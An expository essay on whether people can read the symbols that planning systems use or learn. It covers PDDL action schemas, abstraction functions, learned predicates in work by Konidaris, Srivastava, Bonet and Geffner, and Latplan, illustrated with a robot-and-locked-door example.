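# Reading the Symbols of Planning Systems: How People Interpret What a Planner Has Learned

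## Planning symbols and what it means to read them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that chooses sequences of actions to reach a goal. Most planning systems, or planners, use a symbolic description of the world: names for objects, statements that are true or false of those objects, and rules for when an action works and what it changes. For decades people wrote these descriptions by hand, in words they already understood. Machines now produce many of them from images or by trial and error, and a trained neural network may choose actions without any such description. Researchers now study whether people can read what a planner has learned, and what that reading is useful for.

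The systems discussed here are agents, meaning anything that chooses actions in sequence, whether by search or with a trained network. Agents are harder to read because their actions form a sequence. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that one can find the input features that led a network to pick an action and still not know how that action serves the agent's longer-term goal.

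### A robot, a key and a locked door

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a locked door at one end and a key that fits it. The detailed state includes the angle of every joint, the position of the key to the millimetre and everything in view of the camera. Almost none of that bears on whether the robot can get through the door. A symbolic state keeps only a handful of facts, such as `holding(robot, key)` and `locked(door)`. `robot`, `key` and `door` are objects, while `holding` and `locked` are predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of given objects. The full set of predicates is the vocabulary, and the mapping from detailed states to symbolic ones is the abstraction function. Six facts that can each be true or false give 2⁶ = 64 symbolic states, each of which can correspond to an enormous number of detailed states.

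A predicate's grounding function decides, from the camera image or the sensors, whether a fact such as `holding(robot, key)` is currently true. A programmer might write one that only checks whether the fingers have closed on an object. It would then also return true when the robot grips a pen, and a person who sees only the printed fact couldn't tell. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that grounding by a trained classifier will be "noisy at best". They add that it should approximate how the end user would apply the concept, which is a different target from whatever suits the robot.

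An action schema names an action and lists its preconditions (what must be true first) and its effects (what it makes true or false). In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, opening the door looks like this:

```
(:action open-door
  :parameters   (?r ?k ?d)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?d) (holding ?r ?k)
                     (fits ?k ?d) (locked ?d))
  :effect       (and (open ?d) (not (locked ?d))))
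```

The symbols with question marks are variables, which the planner fills with objects. In English, the action means that a robot can open a door with a key if the robot is at the door and holds the key, the key fits, and the door is locked. Afterwards the door is open and no longer locked. The PDDL also implies that everything else stays as it was, which the English version leaves out.

Applying the schema to a state takes one test and two operations on sets, which Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, set out in the usual form. They treat a state as the set of facts that are true in it, so that any fact missing from the set is false. The action can run if its preconditions form a subset of the state. The next state is then

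s′ = (s \ del) ∪ add

which means: remove the deleted facts, then add the new ones. Let the robot stand at the door with the key in its gripper and the corridor light on:

s = { at(robot, door), holding(robot, key), fits(key, door), locked(door), lit(corridor) }

All four preconditions are in the set, so the action can run. It deletes `locked(door)` and adds `open(door)`:

s′ = { at(robot, door), holding(robot, key), fits(key, door), lit(corridor), open(door) }

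The robot still holds the key and the light is still on, although the schema contains nothing about lights. If the key were on the floor, `holding(robot, key)` would be missing from s, the subset test would fail, and the planner would have to look for an earlier action that adds that fact.

A symbolic model consists of a vocabulary and the action schemas written in it. Given such a model, an initial state and a goal (usually just a few facts, here perhaps only `open(door)`), a planner searches for a plan, such as picking up the key, going to the door and opening it. A policy does the same job by mapping each state to the next action. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) describes reinforcement learning as a setting where the agent has to learn this mapping from rewards, without knowing beforehand how its actions change the world. A policy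 for the corridor could be a network that takes in camera images and outputs motor commands. It might open the door every time without containing anything that anyone has labelled `locked`.

### From hand-written symbols to learned ones

The set update goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), *STRIPS*, described the design in a technical note while they were still programming it, and the conference paper, Fikes and Nilsson (1971), *STRIPS*, followed a year later. Green's earlier system needed extra axioms for everything an action leaves alone, so after each move the program might have to prove that a box across the room was still where it had been. This is called the frame problem. To avoid it, Nilsson and Fikes listed only what an action adds or deletes and assumed that everything else stayed the same.

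They say very little about what the symbols mean, and they hardly need to. When they introduce a formula for pushing a box to a place, built from the predicates BOX and AT, they remark that "the predicates have the obvious interpretation". That interpretation is obvious to anyone who knows English.

PDDL came out of a 1998 planning competition whose organisers wanted different planners to run on the same problems. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) presents a language meant to express the "physics" of a domain (which predicates there are, which actions are possible, what the actions do), without any advice on how to search. The language uses negated effects instead of a separate delete list, hence the `(not (locked ?d))` above. The manual's opening example, about a briefcase, declares the predicate `in` with two arguments but uses it with one in every action. Most people will miss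 the slip because the word makes the meaning clear, but a parser would catch it. PDDL is now the standard language for planning domains, and *PDDL2.1*, a page from ICAPS, the field's main conference, traces its early revisions, which added numerical variables and actions with durations.

Suppose someone renames `open-door` as action 17 and its predicates as p1 to p5. Action 17 now needs p1, p2, p3 and p4, deletes p4 and adds p5. A planner finds exactly the same plans as before, since the search depends only on which symbols match, but a person can no longer tell whether the action opens a door or a drawer. Learned models can look much like this. *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) uses only training triples of an image, the number of an action and the image that followed. Its program works out binary predicates and effects that account for the triples, and trains a classifier to recover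 the predicates from new images. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) takes candidate predicates and keeps adding whichever one most improves a planning score, which it justifies by usefulness to the planner. When selecting predicates, neither method tests whether a person would recognise the result.

Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect that abstractions a system builds for its own efficiency will match human ones. They compare them to Wittgenstein's lion, which we could not understand even if it could talk. But they concede that systems that learn their own representations often outperform those that use representations designed by people, so returning to hand-written symbols can reduce performance. Familiar notation does not ensure that people will understand learned symbols either. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes an agent that builds and validates its own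 PDDL domains, using a prompted language model to propose practice problems that test a hypothesis about a predicate or an action. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system that constructs its first symbolic world from images and a task description, then extends it as the agent explores. A person who knows PDDL can parse such output immediately, but cannot tell from parsing alone whether a given name fits its grounding.

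### What there is to read, and what a reader does with it

A reader may face a single predicate, one action schema, a whole symbolic model or a policy, and these differ in more than length. A model of forty schemas has consequences that are not written in any single schema. Suppose the corridor model also lets the robot put the key down, and lets the door lock when it closes. The robot can then shut itself out by taking a few actions in the wrong order, but a reader can find this out only by combining schemas. Policies vary even more. A person can trace a small decision tree over named facts by hand, whereas a network that works from pixels has no steps that a person can follow in words.

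Glanois and colleagues call a model simulatable if a person can work through it, and decomposable if each of its parts makes sense intuitively. A very deep decision tree over familiar facts is decomposable but hardly simulatable, while a network with only a few hidden nodes may be simulatable. They add that a simple model is not decomposable if its inputs are complicated engineered features. This point fits the renamed door schema fairly well, since its single line of five symbols is easy to compute with but no part of it means anything to the person doing the computing.

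When researchers call a representation readable, they usually mean that a person can use it to do one or more of four tasks.

| Reading task | A question about the corridor robot | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a symbol | In which of these photographs is `holding(robot, key)` true? | The grounding function |
| State what an action does | The robot runs `open-door` in state s. Which facts are true afterwards? | The action schema |
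| Predict behaviour | The key is on the floor. Where does the robot go first? | What the agent actually does |
| Judge purpose | Is it acceptable that the robot leaves the door open? | What the people concerned want |

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. Someone may know what `locked` and `fits` mean and still lose track of the state five steps into a plan; people may not understand a rule even when its semantics are exact. A reader may apply the schema correctly and still be wrong about the world because the gripper is holding a pen. Prediction can require more than the model contains: if two routes to the key are equally good, the model allows both, and the choice depends on how the planner breaks ties. A caretaker who has watched the robot for a week may predict its behavior well without reading any symbols.

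The middle two tasks closely resemble two that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) propose for machine learning in general in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must work out the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what would have to change for the system to produce a different one. For the corridor, a correct answer would be that the robot would go straight to the door if the key were in its gripper. In a seminar report by Baier, Keane and colleagues, *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, a group of planning researchers suggests a stricter test called "teach-back". People who have understood a plan should be able to explain it to somebody else, use the idea in a new situation and identify where it might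 fail.

Unlike the other tasks, judging purpose, also known as validation, requires information that is not in the representation. Suppose the goal is `open(door)`, but the door is a fire door, and the building's owner wants the robot to let a visitor in and then shut it. The model is accurate and the plan reaches the goal, so a reader who checks every schema finds no error, even though nobody wrote down the requirement to shut the door. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to this sort of gap, which they call incompleteness in the formulation of the problem. They distinguish it from uncertainty, which can be quantified. By the same reasoning, they hold that some systems need no explanation, and they give sorting letters by postal code as one example.

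### Interpretable representations, explanations and legible behaviour

People commonly call quite different things "understandable." Glanois and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive quality of a model, present in its representation for an observer able to use it. They use explainability to mean an activity, usually carried out afterwards through a proxy, that aims to clarify or justify what a trained model has done. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability covers both, since they count a system as interpretable if it can either explain itself or be presented in terms that a person understands.

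The narrower usage is worth keeping because the two cases require different checks. If a planner searches with the `open-door` schema, a person reading the schema sees the same text the planner runs on. That text may be wrong about the world, but it accurately states the planner's premises. If a trained network drives the robot instead, and a second program reports, "It turned back because it was not holding the key," the report's fidelity needs testing. Fidelity means how closely a readable description matches what the agent actually does. One test is to put the key in the gripper and see whether the robot still turns back. Sreedharan and colleagues call a similar requirement soundness, meaning that the stated reason should be the real one and the decision should change when the reason no longer holds. They distinguish soundness from user satisfaction, which they distrust as a target because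 people can be content with a misleading explanation that tells them what they want to hear.

With legible behaviour, the observer watches the robot instead of reading text. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguish two inferences the observer makes. Motion is legible if it lets the observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. These properties can conflict. When a robot hand reaches for one of two neighbouring objects, the direct path is the expected one but leaves the target in doubt for a while. A path that bends away from the wrong object reveals the target early but looks odd. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) adds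 a third property for plans. A plan is explicable if it comes close to what the observer expects, given a known goal. In the paper's example, a robot with a protruding arm takes a detour to avoid hitting a wall. The detour is sensible by the robot's own model but inexplicable to an onlooker who has not thought about the arm. The paper calls a plan predictable if few ways of completing it remain open once it is under way, so an explicable plan can still be hard to predict if several equally good plans exist.

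Legible behaviour is easily confused with readable symbols, because the robot may well use symbols to plan that behaviour. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, do this in PDDL. For each candidate goal, they divide the cost of the lowest-cost plan by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the actions observed so far. Suppose that cost is the number of steps, and that the corridor robot may be heading for the door or a charger, either of which takes ten steps. It then picks up the key, which the door plan requires but which would add two steps to the trip to the charger. The ratio is 10/10 = 1 for the door and 10/12 ≈ 0.83 for the charger. To turn each ratio R into a probability, they weight each goal by e^(R/τ), where a small τ makes the modelled observer more decisive. With τ = 0.1 and no prior preference between the goals,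 the door's probability is about 84 per cent. The robot does this calculation internally, and the person in the corridor sees only a robot picking up a key. If an experiment shows that people quickly infer that the robot is heading for the door, that is evidence about its behaviour, not about whether anyone could read its predicates.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Evidence about how people read symbols also varies in how closely it reflects real readers doing real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three kinds. In an application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do all or part of the actual task. For the corridor robot, maintenance technicians might use its symbolic model to find out why it keeps failing at one door. They are assessed on whether they find the fault, and an important baseline is how well they do with an explanation written by another person. In a human-grounded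 evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Volunteers might see the `open-door` schema and a state, then tick the facts that are true after the action. This is cheaper, allows far more participants, and suits general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best when time is short. In a functionally-grounded evaluation, which involves no people, the researcher computes a proxy, such as the number of preconditions per schema or the depth of a decision tree.

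Proxies are the easiest measures to collect and to read too much into. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the class of model or the measure, but also allow them when a method is not yet mature or experiments on people would be unethical. For example, the solver that Ajith and Chamzas use selects, among models that explain the data equally well, the one with the fewest effects and, after that, the fewest preconditions. They justify favoring few effects on the grounds that manipulation actions usually change only a few relevant facts, and make no claim about readers. Citing the short schemas as a sign of readability would require evidence that people understand shorter schemas better even when the predicates in them have no names, which only an experiment with people could provide.

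Formal proofs about learned symbols and tests run on agents alone involve no human subjects, so any evidence they provide about readability is proxy evidence. They need no human subjects when the claim is about the agent, since a survey of volunteers could not establish that an action description is true of the robot. Experiments with lay readers are human-grounded, and so are studies in which students do a toy task with a real robot. The scale has no clear place for the common practice in which a researcher looks at a learned predicate, decides that it means `holding`, and prints that word beside it in the paper. This practice relies on the standard that Doshi-Velez and Kim called "you'll know it when you see it." A person has read the symbol, but that person built the system and knew which symbols to hope for.

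## Formal results on what a learned symbol can mean

Mathematical proofs can show which distinctions a planner must make and whether a description in a person's own words is true of the agent. They also explain why a planner that works perfectly may use a vocabulary nobody recognises.

### Which symbols a planner needs

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, begin with a robot's motor skills and ask what it must know about the world to put them in a workable order. A skill consists of a policy that issues motor commands, a set of detailed states in which it can start (the initiation set) and a condition for stopping. Their opening example is a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock, first on a small grid, then on a large one, then as a physical machine. Once the robot has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it,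 the same four facts are enough to order those skills in all three cases: whether the robot is near the key, is next to the lock or holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

They define a symbol as a name for a test and for the set of states that pass it. Joining two symbols with "and" corresponds to intersecting their sets, "or" to taking the union, and "not" to taking the complement. Let Z₀ be the set of states in which the robot might start, Iᵢ the initiation set of the i-th skill in a plan, and Zᵢ the set of states in which the robot might find itself after that skill. The plan is feasible, meaning that the robot can certainly carry it out to the end, if and only if

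Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ Iᵢ for every step i.

Reaching the goal counts as one more skill, which can start only in goal states.

In this example, the corridor has nine short cells, the door is just beyond cell 9, and the robot already holds the key. "Approach door" can start anywhere and ends in cell 7 or 8. "Open door" works only from cells 6 to 9, because the arm cannot reach the door from further back. The plan is safe because {7, 8} lies inside {6, 7, 8, 9}. Overlap alone would not be enough. If the robot sometimes stopped in cell 5, the two sets would still share cells 7 and 8, but the plan would sometimes fail.

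A planner can therefore test whether any plan is feasible if it has a symbol for each initiation set and a way to compute, in symbols, where each skill leads. Konidaris and colleagues argue that both are also necessary. The condition above holds exactly when the plan is feasible, so any other correct test must be equivalent to it. This argument relies on considering every possible set of starting states. If the robot always reached the door through "approach door", a symbol for cells 7 and 8 would work as well for the precondition of "open door" as one for cells 6 to 9. The result also leaves some freedom in the choice of symbols, because it fixes only which sets the vocabulary must be able to express. Cells 6 to 9 could be expressed by a single symbol, or by one symbol for {6, 9} combined with another for {7, 8}.

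Suppose a person's phrase "near the door" covers cells 5 to 9, while the robot's symbol covers cells 6 to 9. Most people would translate one as the other. If a designer makes `near(door)` the precondition of "open door", the planner will accept plans in which some other skill leaves the robot in cell 5, and the door will stay shut. If the designer keeps the true precondition but uses `near(door)` to describe where "approach door" ends, the planner will reject a plan that always works, because {5, …, 9} is not a subset of {6, …, 9}.

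The set of states a skill can lead to may be arbitrarily hard to describe. Konidaris and colleagues get compact models from skills that end in roughly the same place wherever they start, or that do so for some variables and leave the rest unchanged. They give a procedure that produces PDDL for these skills, and they distinguish two standards of correctness. A model is sound if it predicts exactly the set of states the robot might be in after any plan. It is suitable if it always correctly predicts whether the next skill can start. A corridor model in which "approach door" ends somewhere in cells 6 to 9 is suitable but not sound, because it includes two cells where the robot never stops. This doesn't harm planning, but a person who reads the model to find out where the robot is gets a less accurate answer.

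They tried the procedure on a simulated playroom with 33 continuous features and 20 skills, including pressing buttons and throwing a ball at a bell. It generated 20 symbols from hand-written tests, and a standard planner used them to solve each of three test problems in under three milliseconds. The schema for pressing the green button requires `symbol1`, `symbol2` and `symbol3`, and a reader has to look up their groundings to learn that the hand and the eye must be over the button and the light must be on. Tests learned from examples were too inexact for this kind of planning. For example, one skill may leave the hand anywhere within 0.05 units of the button, and the button skill may work from anywhere in that range. If the learned limit for the button skill is 0.046, the subset test fails and the planner discards a good plan.

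The probabilistic version deals with this by replacing sets with probabilities. A distribution over states now represents where the robot may be, and a classifier returns the probability that a skill can start from a given state. Suppose "approach door" ends in cell 7 with probability 0.5, in cell 8 with probability 0.4 and in cell 5 with probability 0.1. The robot estimates that "open door" can start with probability 0.95 in cells 7 and 8, and with probability 0.2 in cell 5, which it has hardly tried. The probability that it can carry out the plan is

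0.5 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875.

For a longer plan, the planner multiplies these probabilities, updating the distribution before each step on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. A second theorem shows that these two ingredients are enough to compute the probability that any plan can be executed. However, the symbols in this model are harder to read, because each stands for a distribution over the states the robot expects to be in, and there is no longer a sharp test for whether a symbol is true now. To turn sensor data into symbols on a physical robot, Konidaris and colleagues chose, for each group of variables, the symbol whose distribution best fitted the current state.

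That robot learned its own symbols for moving a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. Its schema for taking the bottle out of the cupboard requires the robot to be at the cupboard with its arm stowed, the cupboard to be open, a light switch to be up and the bottle not to be in the cooler. The robot has no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard" and doesn't need one, because in this task the bottle can only be in the cooler, the cupboard or the gripper, and the schema rules out the cooler and the gripper. If somebody put the bottle on the floor, the precondition would still hold. The switch condition is even stranger to a human reader, because "up" turns the cupboard light off and a person would want it on. The light has to be off because it washes out the printed markers that the robot uses to recognise the bottle.

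Konidaris and colleagues conclude that the right symbols for a robot depend on its skills. A robot that drives to the middle of a wall needs symbols like `AtLeftWall`. In the same room, it needs symbols like `LowerLeftCorner` if it instead follows walls until it meets a corner or a door. People who move around the room differently have no particular reason to divide it up in either way. The symbols also may not carry over to the robot's next task. *Learning Portable Representations*, a later paper on the same problem, identifies their dependence on the current task as a major shortcoming.

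### When a description is true of the agent

Whether a person's words accurately describe an agent depends on how those words group the detailed states. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, formally define the abstraction function as a mapping f from a set X of detailed states onto a set S of symbolic states that is no larger than X. They write γ(s) for the set of detailed states that f maps to a symbolic state s. If the only predicates are `near(door)` and `locked(door)`, then when the door is locked, f maps cells 5 to 9 to the same symbolic state.

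An action description is realizable if the agent can bring about the stated effect from every detailed state that meets the precondition. In symbols:

for every x in X such that f(x) satisfies the precondition, the agent can reach some x′ such that f(x′) satisfies the effect.

The sentence "if the robot is near the locked door, it can open it" is not realizable as a description of the skill "open door", because cell 5 meets the precondition and the skill fails there. But an agent that plans could step forward from cell 5 to cell 6 and then open the door, so the same sentence is realizable as a description of what the whole agent can achieve. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) describe agents in this second way in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*. They take the abstraction function from the earlier paper, build it from predicates in the user's vocabulary,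 and require that the agent can carry out a capability from any detailed state that meets its precondition. They also warn that such vocabularies can be inaccurate. For example, if `on(a, b)` is defined as "same horizontal position, and a is higher than b", it would be true even if a hung in mid-air.

The forall-exists abstraction is Srivastava and colleagues' closest notion to "realizable", a word they do not use. It requires that if an abstract action can lead from s to s′, then every detailed state in s has some outcome in s′. For deterministic actions, this means that states with the same description before the action must have the same description after it.

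When this condition fails, the symbols may omit something that matters for prediction. After "approach door" the robot is in cell 7 or 8, so "open door" always works. Someone who knows only that the robot is near a locked door has to allow for failure, because the robot might be in cell 5. The result depends on how the robot got there, which the symbols do not record. Srivastava and colleagues call an abstraction Markovian if this history never matters, and prove that every forall-exists abstraction is Markovian. They also prove that a modeller can safely drop predicates as long as no action has them in its precondition. In the corridor, replacing the exact cell with `near(door)` drops a fact that is in the precondition of "open door".

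A planner's action can have a name anyone understands and still be impossible for the robot to carry out. In the standard textbook model of stacking blocks, a robot can pick up any block that has nothing on top of it, provided its gripper is empty. With a real arm, every path to the block may be obstructed. Srivastava and colleagues remark that the textbook description would suit a robot that was infinitely tall, or fixed to an infinitely high ceiling, and that lifted blocks by suction or magnetism. A 2015 version of their paper describes a robot emptying a dishwasher whose best plan may be to pick up a plate that it can't grasp because a spatula is in the way.

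Leaving out detail can also give an action several possible outcomes, and the "or" between them can be read in two ways. Suppose a robot's gripper ends up to the left or right of a block depending on the direction from which it put the block down. A model that omits the direction must list both outcomes. The robot chooses the direction, so it can get whichever outcome it needs. Srivastava and colleagues call this angelic nondeterminism. Under the usual "demonic" reading, the environment determines the outcome, so a planner would wrongly conclude that no plan guarantees a gripper on the left. A person could easily make the same mistake if the notation does not show whether the robot or the environment controls the outcome.

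### Why data do not single out the human vocabulary

A complete record of a small system's states and transitions would not be enough to determine which predicates a person would use. For example, let p mean "the door is locked", q mean "the light is on", and r mean "exactly one of p and q is true".

| State | p: door locked | q: light on | r: p differs from q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | false |
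| B | true | false | true |
| C | false | true | true |
| D | false | false | false |

The predicates p and r separate the four states as well as p and q do, since q is true exactly when p differs from r. There are 4! = 24 ways to give four states different pairs of true-or-false labels. If we count two vocabularies as the same when they differ only in the order of the predicates or in which value counts as true, 24/8 = 3 vocabularies remain: {p, q}, {p, r} and {q, r}. Three predicates and eight states give 8!/48 = 840 vocabularies, and six predicates and 64 states give more than 10⁸⁴.

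A preference for short models can break the tie. If the robot can lock and unlock the door and switch the light on and off, four schemas in p and q suffice, each with one precondition and one effect. In p and r, each action needs two schemas, making eight, because unlocking the door, for example, also changes r in a direction that depends on the light. The human vocabulary gives the shorter model here, but this depends on what the robot can do. If the robot instead has one switch that toggles the lock and the light together, and a button that toggles only the light, the model in p and q needs six schemas, four for the switch and two for the button. In p and r, the switch changes only p and the button changes only r, so four schemas suffice, and the shorter model now contains r, a predicate for which English has no word.

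### First-order models from the shape of a graph

Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, apply a preference of this kind to a graph with a node for each state and an arrow for each transition. The nodes have no content, and the arrows are labeled with at most an action type, such as "move" or "pick up". The program has to construct objects, predicates and action schemas that produce a state graph with exactly the same structure.

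The program searches for a model in two stages. It first chooses the number of schemas, predicates and objects, and the number of arguments each schema and predicate takes. For each choice, it writes a logical formula that has a solution only if some model of that size fits the input graphs, then uses a SAT solver, a tool for finding solutions to such formulas, to look for one. Bonet and Geffner proved that every solution gives a model that accounts for the input graphs, and that every model of the chosen size that accounts for them and uses each of its possible actions at least once appears among the solutions, up to renaming.

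This is a strong guarantee about the graphs given to the program. It does not guarantee that there is only one model, that the model will fit larger problems, or that the predicates will resemble any human concept. The experiments show each of these limits. On a graph of an agent moving in a 4 × 3 grid, with only 12 states and four types of action, 229 of the sampled choices of size produced a model that fitted. Of these, 78 also passed tests on other graphs, 141 failed them, and the remaining ten checks did not finish. Models that passed can still be hard to read. Bonet and Geffner usually printed a solution picked at random, but for this grid that one was complex, so they chose a more intuitive one by hand.

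Other results look familiar. For the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, the program received the 27 states and 78 transitions of the version with three disks and three pegs. It found a model based on whether a disk is clear and whether one disk is *not* on another, and the model also passed tests with a fourth disk or a fourth peg. For stacking blocks, people normally write the three predicates `clear`, `ontable` and `on`. One learned model uses only two, because it merges `ontable` and `on` into a single relation. This relation means that the first block is not on the second when it is applied to two different blocks, and that the block is not on the table when it is applied to a block and itself. A person has to separate the two cases again to understand it. Bonet and Geffner added the names in all these models after interpreting the results.

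Minimising the number of symbols does not always make them meaningful. Bonet and Geffner first looked for models without objects or relations, minimising either the number of true-or-false variables or the number that change at each step. They got Gray codes, binary codes in which neighbouring entries differ in one digit, which they could not interpret. Schemas with arguments worked better because the same relations and actions must apply to many objects, which rules out many arbitrary codes. Even then, they only set upper limits on the sizes and did not rank the models within those limits.

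Occhipinti, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Planning Representations That Are Grounded*, add such a ranking, which favours actions with fewer arguments, then fewer and smaller predicates, then fewer effects and finally fewer preconditions. Each state is now a parsed image, a list of objects with visual relations such as `left`, `below` and `overlap`, and the program builds candidate predicates from this list. Different images must receive different symbolic descriptions, and the symbolic actions must lead to the same successors as the recorded ones. If a solution meets these conditions on a complete set of states, its planning graph has the same structure as the data.

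Another theorem covers images generated from a hidden, hand-written model. If the program can rebuild the model's predicates from the visual relations, the hidden model is one of the solutions, but it need not be the simplest, and the program may return another. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates, the hidden model's actions take up to five arguments and the learned model's take up to four. Both models gave an optimal plan of 156 steps on a large test puzzle. Occhipinti and colleagues call the learned models "equally meaningful and interpretable", but this is their own judgement, and they again supplied the names. Some of the models' familiarity also comes from the visual relations, which people chose.

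Occhipinti and colleagues gave one of those names, `armempty`, to a fact that the program learned in a domain where a robot carries keys across a grid. The fact's grounding function checks whether every key lies in some cell, not whether the arm is empty. Within that domain the two conditions always agree, much as "not in the cooler or the gripper" agreed with "in the cupboard" for the bottle. A reader who relies on the name will make correct predictions until a key is somewhere that the domain did not allow for.

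### The case for a symbolic interface

Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that a system's own abstractions will match human ones, including those in *From Skills to Symbols* and in Bonet and Geffner's work, both of which they cite. They argue for symbols as a lingua franca because people want to give AI systems explicit advice and get explanations of the same kind back. Without shared symbols, people would have to learn the machine's internal representation or exchange raw data with it, such as images, videos and motion trajectories. Kambhampati and colleagues consider the first option a poor way to design our own future, and argue that the second puts an intolerable mental load on people once a task involves long sequences of decisions and explicit knowledge. They conclude that an agent needs a layer of symbols that people already understand, whatever it uses internally. They leave open whether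 intelligence itself requires internal symbols.

Much of the argument depends on the step about mental load, which has only indirect support. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that this load may be why people developed symbolic language, and note that people coin terms even for largely tacit skills such as basketball moves. They do not compare how well people do with symbols and with video. Their conclusion can still hold despite some doubt on this point, because they want symbols to be used alongside images and demonstrations.

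A more serious objection is that, according to the theorems, symbols that suffice for planning need not match human concepts, so a translation may not exist. The mismatch itself strengthens Kambhampati and colleagues' case for a separate layer, because if a planner can work perfectly with `symbol11`, people can't count on reading its internal vocabulary directly. But translation remains a real difficulty. A person's vocabulary can express a skill's precondition exactly only if it never gives the same description to two states that differ in whether the skill works. "Near the door" fails this requirement because it covers both cell 5 and cell 6.

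An inexact vocabulary can still support true statements. All the cells from which "open door" works count as near the door, so a robot in cell 3 can truthfully explain that it could not open the door because it was not near it. It cannot truthfully promise that the skill will work whenever it is near the door, but it can promise that it will be able to open the door, because from cell 5 it can first move to cell 6 by itself. Human words may therefore fit an agent's overall capabilities more closely than its separate skills, although this depends on the agent being able to make that move. If a step in the floor between cells 5 and 6 stopped the robot's wheels, the second promise would also be false.

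The remaining option is to add a word, such as "within reach" for cells 6 to 9. Kambhampati and colleagues treat this as a research problem in its own right, which they call vocabulary expansion. The system has to detect that the shared vocabulary lacks a concept, then get it from the person, perhaps by highlighting the relevant part of an image. They propose using methods from tutoring software to teach the person a concept if the person has no suitable one either. They see a particular risk when a system uses symbols to interpret demonstrations, because it may settle on a wrong explanation in its existing words and never detect the gap. In the corridor, a missing word would show up as two attempts, one from cell 5 and one from cell 6, that the person describes identically but that turn out differently, and a robot that always stops in cell 7 or 8 will never produce that pair.

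## Inspection of the vocabularies that machines invent

Because many vocabularies can serve a planner equally well, nobody can tell in advance whether a method will produce symbols that people recognise. Most researchers find out by looking at the learned schemas, or at drawings of the situations in which a predicate is true. They are interpreting the output of their own systems, but their papers are still the best evidence of what invented symbols look like, and several contain enough detail for an outsider to check the interpretation.

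### Latplan and its unnamed bits

Latplan solves puzzles from pictures alone. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) tested it on a photograph cut into a 3 × 3 sliding puzzle, among other tasks. The training data are pairs of images showing the board before and after a legal move, with no labels for the tiles, the grid or the action of sliding. To set a problem, a person supplies one picture of the scrambled board and one of the finished photograph.

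The first step is to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In Latplan every unit of that layer has to end up true or false. To get there, each unit computes a probability π for "true" and for "false", adds random noise g to the logarithm of each, divides by a "temperature" τ, and normalises:

zᵢ = exp((gᵢ + ln πᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((gⱼ + ln πⱼ)/τ)

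Training gradually lowers τ. Without the noise, a unit with a probability of 0.8 for "true" outputs 0.8 at τ = 1 and about 0.999999 at τ = 0.1. The values are therefore graded early on, when the network needs small differences to learn from, and almost binary at the end. Rounding the values of an ordinary autoencoder would not work, because its decoder would not have learned to draw pictures from zeros and ones.

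After training, the encoder turns any picture of the puzzle into a string of bits, and the decoder turns a string of bits into a picture. The next step is to learn action rules over the bits, which Asai and Fukunaga tried in two ways. One writes PDDL directly but needs pictures of every possible transition. The other learns from a small subset of transitions, but its rules remain inside a network, so there is no PDDL to read. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper also called *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, removed this trade-off. A second autoencoder sorts the transitions into numbered actions, and further networks learn preconditions and effects in a form that translates directly into PDDL. A standard planner then searches for a path from the bits of the starting picture to the bits of the goal picture, and the decoder draws every state along the way. One result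 was an optimal 14-step plan for a 4 × 4 puzzle.

Those pictures are easy to follow, and anyone who has played with a sliding puzzle can check that each move is legal. The PDDL is much harder to follow. Asai and colleagues print a sample with 200 propositions, `z0` to `z199`, and several hundred actions. Action `a1` requires, among other things, that `z16` is false and `z36` is true, and it makes `z60` true and `z87` false. In a hand-written model of the same puzzle, a single schema called `slide-up` covers every tile because it has variables for the tile and its position. Latplan's propositions and actions have no variables, so a reader who works out one action learns nothing about the next. For much the same reason, the system needs retraining whenever someone adds an object.

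A reader could try to learn what `z36` means by flipping that bit and looking at the decoded picture. This may fail because nothing in the training makes one bit stand for one fact. The 4 × 4 puzzle has 16!/2 ≈ 10¹³ arrangements reachable by sliding, and 44 bits are enough to number them. Two hundred bits allow about 10⁶⁰ strings, so nearly all strings correspond to no arrangement, and flipping a bit may produce a picture of an impossible board or a blur. Asai and Fukunaga acknowledge that the meaning of a state is "not necessarily clear to a human observer", and they offer the pictures as the remedy.

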